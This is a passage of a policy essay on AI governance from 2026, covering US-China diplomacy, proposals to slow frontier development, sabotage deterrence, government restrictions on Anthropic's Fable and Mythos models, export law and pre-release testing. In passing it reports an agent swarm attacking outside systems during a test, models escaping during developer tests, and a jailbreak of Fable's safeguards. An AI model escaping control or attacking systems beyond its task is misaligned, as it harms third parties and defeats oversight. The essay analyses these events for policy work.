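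In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, knows of no stronger language on the subject in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But the Chinese essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies seem less worried. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely. jacquesthibs has the impression that the firms take human-level AI seriously but have not yet absorbed the idea of AI far beyond that level. If that is right, and if officials think as the firms do, *G* is still positive for both governments.

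### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China began serious talks about AI in late September 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other.

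Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, thought later talks could address subjects including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he added that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

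Trump ruled out a slowdown at the same summit, saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He said the United States led China by a year or more and that he did not want to open American AI up. Shortly before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

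Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. VOA points out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

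The Shenzhen understanding had a precedent. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that agreement as a foundation for further cooperation. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of weapon, but "major" military actions are harder to define than a nuclear launch.

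None of these agreements limits AI development. Either country could train a model a thousand times larger than any existing one, using any method and any number of chips, without breaking a promise to the other. Bessent effectively said this when he told an interviewer that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that America must stay ahead.

The incident channel could still become useful under a treaty, because a government that sees a suspicious building or is attacked by an escaped model needs a way to ask for an explanation before it acts. Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), so the guardrails may soon become more specific.

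China's official position is more supportive of international governance than Washington's, but it doesn't include a halt. Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to guard against AI's risks together and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A two-country council like the one in the MIRI draft would therefore suit Trump better than Xi, though Beijing has also welcomed the bilateral dialogue.

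Beijing also objects to the terms on which Americans propose restraint. 青原 accuses certain countries of repeatedly imposing export controls, splitting the AI supply chain and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips. Beijing could see a treaty that stopped development while such rules stayed in force as an American victory that also required China to accept inspectors.

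### Slowing down, and who would stay second

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

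Amodei's word for the proposal is *pacing*, which would let training continue while giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to check it. It has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators the sort of continuing access that an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
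3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models are good enough to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with Amodei, but the US and Chinese governments did not. Trump called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy", and a Chinese spokesperson responded by warning against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Part of the Chinese reaction is easy to understand, because Amodei's essay also called a Chinese lead a grave danger and argued for keeping restrictions on chip sales to China, as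 KPBS explains in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A single company can therefore achieve very little by waiting, which supports Amodei's claim that coordination is necessary.

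On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different scheme, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that the score is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. The companies now broadly favour restraint, but they face the same problem of definition as the treaty drafters.

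The country in second place would catch up under a common ceiling but not under a common speed limit. Suppose the United States leads China by a year. If both countries halve their speed, China needs two years to reach today's American level, and the United States is still ahead when it gets there. If both instead accept a ceiling at today's American level, China reaches it in a year and the lead disappears.

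Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing" the American lead. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. The obvious way to do so is to restrict China's supply of chips. If Beijing expects to fall further behind without an agreement, a limit on both sides becomes attractive.

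The argument is strong on China's incentives, but America's leverage from controlling chip sales may be weakening. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks China's chip industry is many years behind. Trump has said that if America refuses to sell chips, China will make them.

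China can also retaliate by withholding minerals that American industry needs. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a Chinese leadership eager to stop escalating export controls, which suggests that the American controls hurt. They are most useful in bargaining if Washington is willing to relax them in exchange for Chinese restraint. It currently offers no such exchange, so the controls encourage China to build its own chips without giving it a reason to slow down.

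### Getting a treaty through Washington

Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, report in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that the arms-control negotiators they consulted expect no treaty with China. These negotiators know how governments negotiate, but their experience comes from weapons that governments wanted to keep. It would be a poorer guide if both sides came to see superintelligence as a danger to its owner.

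Even a president who wanted a treaty would need the Senate, because the American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve it, or 67 if all 100 vote. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats will hold 56 seats, so a treaty that all of them supported would also need 11 Republican votes. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against.

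A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, as Nixon did in 1972 with an interim limit on Soviet and American missiles, or by acting alone. But the next president can abandon an agreement that a predecessor made alone, as Trump did in 2018 when he left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. China would have reason to ask how long the United States would stay in an AI agreement, especially if the agreement required China to dismantle something.

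Public opinion is a smaller obstacle. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polls in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. These answers show broad support for caution, but not for a treaty or for Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Wiblin also ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the Republican defeat.

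Congress could restrict development at home without a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Reason* magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the precursor list would criminalise models already in use. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

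Supporters would probably need 60 senators to end debate on such a bill, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto from Trump. Wiblin thinks this would be very hard at today's level of concern, and expects more from measures with support in both parties, such as whistleblower protection and stronger chip controls. Congress also cannot make an unwilling president negotiate, so an American treaty in the next two years depends on Trump changing his mind.

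An American ban would also leave Chinese companies free to catch up, perhaps within the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate. In the same week as Amodei's essay, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from leading American models through *distillation* (training one model on another's answers). China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the charge as groundless. If Chinese progress depends partly on American models, an American ban would slow China too, and catching up would take longer than a simple comparison suggests.

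### From sanctions to force

If a treaty inspector found a forbidden project, other members could publish the evidence, stop selling chips and repair parts to the violator, freeze its assets or impose wider sanctions. These measures can work against a small country that imports its hardware, but they work slowly, and a large hidden cluster might finish training within a month.

Even sanctions would be difficult to impose on the United States or China. Each has a veto in the UN Security Council and an economy large enough to hurt any country that punishes it. The most believable penalty for either is the other leaving the treaty and racing again. That might deter a government that values the treaty, but one that has just decided to race has already accepted that risk.

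The earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further. It lets members take "protective actions", including hacking, seizing chips and military attacks on hardware, when there is credible evidence that somebody is about to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try economic restrictions and appeal to the Security Council. They would also promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action. It is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping that promise after a missile hit one of its data centres.

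Past attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them but had drawbacks. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to pursue a bomb more seriously and in secret. An AI project might recover faster than either programme, since a copy of the model's weights could survive the destruction of the building. Iran and Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas some states where AI is being developed do.

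### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States may threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that great powers are already in such a stand-off, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

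The argument starts with a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence. The rival may dominate everyone else if it succeeds and keeps control, and everyone may suffer if it loses control. Both outcomes threaten the first state, so it has a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. It could recruit an insider, corrupt a training run by hacking, cut the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect an open bid for dominance to succeed, and so none should make one.

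MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before it finishes, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. In the compliance condition, MAIM works mainly by making *G* harder to obtain, so the relevant probability is the chance of detecting the project multiplied by the chance that sabotage works. With a 74% chance of detection and a 50% chance of successful sabotage, the project fails only 37% of the time.

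It is unclear what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is a single event, but AI abilities grow gradually and a rival can't measure them from outside. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself rapidly. That would be a sensible trigger if it had a definite starting point. But by Amodei's account, self-improvement of this kind has begun across the industry, and Zhipu is openly aiming for it. Nobody has publicly threatened to attack either country's laboratories over this. Governments may not see the danger that the theory assumes they see, or they may be unwilling to act on it.

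Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need exact lines, since nuclear powers have long lived with vague ones. A vague line can lead a cautious government to stop well short of it, but a frightened government may also attack too soon. Since most alarms would probably be false, a state that sabotaged every suspicious site would mostly be attacking cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres.

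Critics worry most about escalation. Writing for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warn in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that strikes on a nuclear-armed rival's territory could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, starting with covert hacking and leaving physical attack until last, and that they build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would make a limited attack less deadly, but the victim still could not be sure that the attack would stay limited.

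A state that expected sabotage could also spread out its chips, bury them or keep several copies of everything, which would make sabotage less reliable and a treaty harder to verify. Defenders of MAIM can answer that the threat only has to hold long enough for governments to negotiate something better, and that it could support a treaty by showing both sides what they would face without one. If MAIM were permanent, nervous governments would have to judge secret projects correctly again and again, with very little time to decide.

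### States that never sign

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record among its members, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. If one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, an AI treaty could fail because a single country stayed out and built one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition, which is a reasonable place to start. Trump suggested in November that no other country was close to either. But if both stopped, their lead over other countries might last only a couple of years, as Scher and colleagues estimate.

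The coalition would have strong leverage over outsiders that need chips if the main supplier countries, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, joined it and sold only to members who accepted inspection. An outsider would then have to use the chips it already owned, smuggle in more, or build its own chip industry, which takes many years. Denying it hardware would work best in the early years, because as algorithms improve, the same results require less hardware.

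Companies might also move to a country outside the treaty and take their engineers with them. Trump has already said that, for economic reasons, he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. A treaty would need similar rules in every member country, and probably limits on investment and on the work that specialists could do elsewhere.

Most countries will never come near the frontier of AI development and would have to decide whether joining was worthwhile. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered such countries help with civilian nuclear power. An AI treaty could offer medical and scientific models, access to existing AI services, and a share in whatever development the rules still permitted. The offer would have to be generous, because these countries start from a weak position. 青原 cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91%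 of the industry's venture capital, and complains that most developing countries have little say in the rules. To their governments, a halt might look like a decision to freeze AI development while others are ahead.

A state might still refuse every offer and start building a superintelligence. It would not have agreed to inspections, so the treaty's members could rely only on intelligence, trade restrictions and threats. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. That conclusion is hard to avoid if a single superintelligence would kill everyone, because the treaty would fail if even one outsider finished building one. But the members would have to be confident enough in the danger, and in their intelligence about a particular building, to bomb a country that had not violated any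 agreement.

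## Restricting civilian access to the strongest models

A government can decide who uses AI within its reach without another country's agreement. In June 2026 the US government limited access to leading American models twice, and the first time, users worldwide lost access. These two cases are most of the practical evidence on the argument's fourth premise, that governments can restrict civilian access with tolerable downsides.

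### Degrees of access

| Level of access | Who can use the model | Example | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone with enough chips, who can also alter it | DeepSeek-V3 | No |
| Public use of a hosted model | Anyone with an account | Fable 5 on its release, June 2026 | Yes, within hours |
| Public use after official testing | Anyone with an account, after a delay | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Yes |
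| Vetted organisations | Those the developer or government selects | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, if nobody has leaked it |
| Government only | Officials and their contractors | The review period in the June 2026 executive order | Yes, if the government agrees |
| No use | Nobody | Models above the MIRI draft's training limit | There is nothing to withdraw |

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users send it requests over the internet without ever receiving the weights. The developer can therefore cut off everyone's access, which nobody can do once the weights are published.

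A rule can restrict who uses, studies or builds a model, and each restriction guards against a different danger. Limits on use protect against people who would use a model for crime or war. Limits on studying a model, for example by probing its safeguards or examining its weights, make it harder to defeat the safeguards or copy the model. Limits on building protect against a model that nobody can control, which may do harm before it is released to customers.

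The models that escaped in 2026 got out during their developers' own tests, so barring customers from using them would not have prevented the escapes. People who mainly fear superintelligence therefore have little reason to care who is allowed to use today's models, except that revenue from customers funds the next ones.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself imposed the year's first restriction on 7 April, when it announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, it gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including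 a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix their software first. The independent programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

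How much a head start achieves depends on who gets it. Suppose maintainers with access look after a share *s* of the world's important software and repair half of their remaining flaws every *h* months. If attackers get a similar model after *L* months, the share of flaws still open is:

(1 − *s*) + *s* × 2^(−*L*/*h*)

If *s* is 60%, *h* is two months and *L* is six months, about 48% of the flaws are still open, most of them in software whose maintainers never had access. If *s* is 90%, only about 21% are still open. Giving more organisations access therefore helps defenders a lot.

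A longer list also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of letting the model reach an attacker, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 organisations and 65% with 210. Anthropic's list was growing from roughly the first number to the second that spring. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, which officials approved. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China, and according to the *Washington Post* the longer list damaged their trust in Anthropic.

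### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's first formal response to models like Mythos was an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

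The 30 days therefore come before the first vetted outsiders get the model, and the public may not get it until months after they do. The order also says that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and an early version would reportedly have made the review compulsory. Ten days after signing the order, which made the review voluntary, the administration forced two models off the market.

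### The directive of 12 June

The main events are well documented:

- *9 June.* Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners.
- *11 June.* Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards.
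- *12 June.* At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those working for Anthropic in the United States. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone.
- *26 June.* The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- *30 June.* The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

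Anthropic and the government disagree about why this happened and whether it was justified. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the jailbreak gave access to something like a working cyberweapon and that Amodei had refused to fix it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours that morning asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details.

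Most of the published evidence about the jailbreak supports Anthropic. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code that had alarmed people. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the response was disproportionate. But Anthropic ran those tests and gave Moussouris the report, while the government did not release its own evidence. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

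The jailbreak may also have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed source who says officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with it. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. If officials were mainly worried about who had Mythos, fixing Fable's safeguards could not have resolved that worry.

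The second restriction came on 25 June, after White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI agreed but wrote that such a process should not become permanent because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. The government dropped the limits about two weeks later. By then the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

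After these two cases, few developers would treat the review as optional. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, largely agrees. The administration finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the rules covered.

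### Nationality and export law

The June directive shows that a state can end public access to a hosted model in an evening. The state had to reach only one company, which was on its own territory, held the weights and was willing to obey.

The directive also shows that nationality is a poor way to decide who may use an online service. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so a rule about foreigners became a ban on everyone. The National Law Review points out that companies also build models into sales software, programming tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may use a restricted model without knowing it. A nationality rule also excludes allied governments and some of the engineers who would have to fix the model, but not American criminals or anyone who borrows an American's account.

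The legal basis was weak too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department sends such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to China, but had never sent one this broad. The letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied to all foreign citizens except US permanent residents.

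A deeper difficulty is identifying what anyone exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three candidates:

- *The weights* fit export law best, because they are a file that somebody could send abroad. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them.
- *Dangerous answers*, such as instructions for an attack, might count as controlled information. But the letter named whole models, not kinds of answer.
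- *Access to the running model* is what the government wanted to stop, and export law has not traditionally covered the remote use of software. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law in this way in January 2026, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not reach so far.

The Commerce Department could answer that access amounts to export because it lets a rival copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. A skilled programmer can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, too, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States explicitly excludes that version. A company sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government lifted the directive a week later. The next administration that wants this power will probably face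 the same legal doubts unless Congress passes a law first.

Officials have to decide which abilities justify restricting a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two tests. Under an *incremental-risk* test, a government restricts a model only if the model lets an attacker do more than other available tools do. Under a *capability* test, it can restrict a model for having a dangerous ability, even if many other models have the same ability. Anthropic's defence of Fable relied on the incremental-risk test, but the government's action makes more sense under the capability test.

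The capability test is easier to apply, because officials need to examine only one model. They can use it to restrict a model before a new ability spreads, but it has little effect afterward. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware in a demonstration that same week. A government that applied the capability test consistently would have had to withdraw that model too.

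### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. The only versions companies could easily export were weak ones, typically with 40-bit keys. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 10^12. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, tried enough of them in eight days to read a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. The 128-bit keys in the American version had about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

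The controls failed partly because foreigners could write the same software. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. PGP, an encryption program by the American Phil Zimmermann, also spread abroad over the internet from 1991. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which the rules allowed them to export, and scanned it back into computers in Europe. Meanwhile, American companies were losing sales, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect customers' card numbers.

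The courts added pressure. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was a form of speech and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restricted it, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed the export of most strong encryption. The Supreme Court had not yet ruled on the issue, so Hoefer's claim that the arguments of that period settled the government's right to control code seems too strong.

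The weakened products caused harm long afterwards. In 2015, researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which some software still supported.

A frontier model is easier to control than encryption in one important way. A good programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. The government can therefore deny people a hosted model until someone else builds an equal one. Published weights are much more like the encryption program PGP, because copies spread at once.

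The encryption rules were better than the 2026 review in that their threshold was public. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government published the key lengths that required a licence, so a company could work out its obligations while the intelligence agencies' methods stayed secret. A developer in 2026 could not look up what level of hacking ability in its model would lead the NSA to get involved.

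### What people lose

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, which is too short to show what customers would lose under a lasting restriction. Other Anthropic models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. People who favour restrictions can fairly say that customers lost only the newest model's improvements over the previous one, and they can make the same argument about a treaty that lets existing models run.

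That difference is small for most office work, but it can account for the model's whole value on the hardest problems, such as finding flaws that decades of human review had missed, as Mythos did. The difference also grows with every new generation if officials keep improving their models while civilians keep the old ones.

Restricting access could cause many deaths by delaying new drugs. Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, and says that trials and regulatory approval typically take seven or eight years. If restrictions delay a discovery by six months, the drug will usually reach patients about six months later, however long the trials take. For a drug that saves 20,000 lives a year, that would mean about 10,000 more deaths. A government could avoid much of this by vetting drug companies and large hospitals and giving them access. A doctoral student or a small laboratory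 in a poor country would have more trouble getting approved, and officials would never learn what they might have discovered.

Restricting access does more immediate harm to defenders. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may both start by asking a model to find it. Moussouris argues that defenders will not keep up with attackers unless they can use models exactly as Amazon's researchers had used Fable.

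To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Such errors are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. If one in 1,000 people asking about software flaws is an attacker, a filter that blocks 99% of attackers and 5% of everyone else will block about 50 honest people for every attacker it blocks.

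Vetting reduces this problem by letting known defenders use the model with weaker filters. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering security professionals three levels of such access. The maintainers who most need help may still not get access. Many are volunteers, who write much of the software that others rely on and may have neither an employer to vouch for them nor time to apply.

Outside researchers would also lose the ability to test the strongest models, which would hurt everyone who relies on their findings. Amazon's staff could find a weakness in Fable because they had access to it. If only officials had the model, nobody outside the government or the developer could check what either said about its safety. Public access to a hosted model lets researchers test how it responds, but they need the weights to examine how it works inside. They can do that with open-weight models, but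 those models may lack the newest one's most worrying abilities.

### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the strongest hosted ones by some months. Restricting a hosted model therefore denies its abilities to determined people only until an open model catches up, a delay written as *L* in the Glasswing calculation. If *L* is six months, a government that restricts a model for three years gets six months of protection, while honest users who rely on hosted services go without it for all three years.

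For some tasks *L* is already zero. Anthropic's list of models that could reproduce Fable's attack code includes Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. Reproducing that code was an easy task, and it does not show that any open model could match Mythos at finding new flaws.

Restrictions might lengthen *L*, because distillation requires access to the model. This is probably the best argument for restricting even harmless uses of a new model, since developers can also train a rival model on harmless answers. The argument's strength depends on how much Chinese progress comes from distillation, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

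The conditions that satisfied American officials about Fable cannot work for open models because, as Leicht explains in *Locked Down*, anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards out. A government would have to forbid developers from publishing dangerous open models to stop the public from using them, and an American ban alone would leave Chinese models available. Restricting access for more than a few months therefore requires other states' agreement, so the fourth premise depends on the third.

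Governments still have some control through hardware because large models need expensive chips to run, and the R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. But if the Hindustan Times column is right about how cheap that hardware will soon be, a criminal gang or any of thousands of ordinary companies could afford to run an advanced Chinese model. Restricting access to a hosted model is most useful when defenders use a known period to prepare, as in Project Glasswing, and much less useful as a permanent barrier.

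### Testing with the power to block release

Compulsory testing is the main milder alternative. Amodei proposed it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, just before the June directive. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass an official inspection before they carry passengers. A qualified outsider would test each model for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the release or reverse it. The tester could be a public agency or a private body that the government licensed and inspected.

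According to Quartz (2026), the proposed rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research and development. These thresholds would put the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spare small firms, which counts against Sacks's accusation that Anthropic is seeking regulation to protect itself from competitors.

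They would also miss a small firm with a dangerous model. The compute threshold, like the one in the MIRI draft, would become less effective as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

Such a law would improve on the June directive. Developers would know in advance which dangers counted and who would judge them, and Amodei wants explicit protection against political favouritism. Officials would have a lawful way to stop a bad release without having to classify a conversation with an AI model as an export. Most users would keep their access, because models would normally be released after testing.

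The power to block a release matters more than the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal, under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not stop a release. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would not delay releases. Under Amodei's plan, an understaffed agency might cause long delays unless the law set a deadline and specified what would happen if the agency missed it. With only about five frontier developers, a well-funded public tester could probably keep up. CAISI's work on GPT-5.6 took no more than a few weeks.

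Testing before release suits misuse better than loss of control. An expert can ask a model to attack a practice network and see whether it succeeds, and criminals gain access only when the model is released. A model that might act against its developer is dangerous before release. The power to block a model covers deployment, so staff could run it for months before an official saw it, unless the law counted a company's own use as deployment. Someone could still steal a model that failed the test, so Amodei would require strong security for the weights. He also accepts that governments may need harsher measures if the most powerful systems come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

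## Placing development under state control

Amodei's testing plan would leave companies to decide what to build. A government that owned or directed a laboratory could make that decision itself, and could stop a dangerous training run before there was a model to steal. The argument's fifth premise is that this would be safer. But "control" can mean very different things, some of which would barely affect what a laboratory trains.

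### From contracts to ownership

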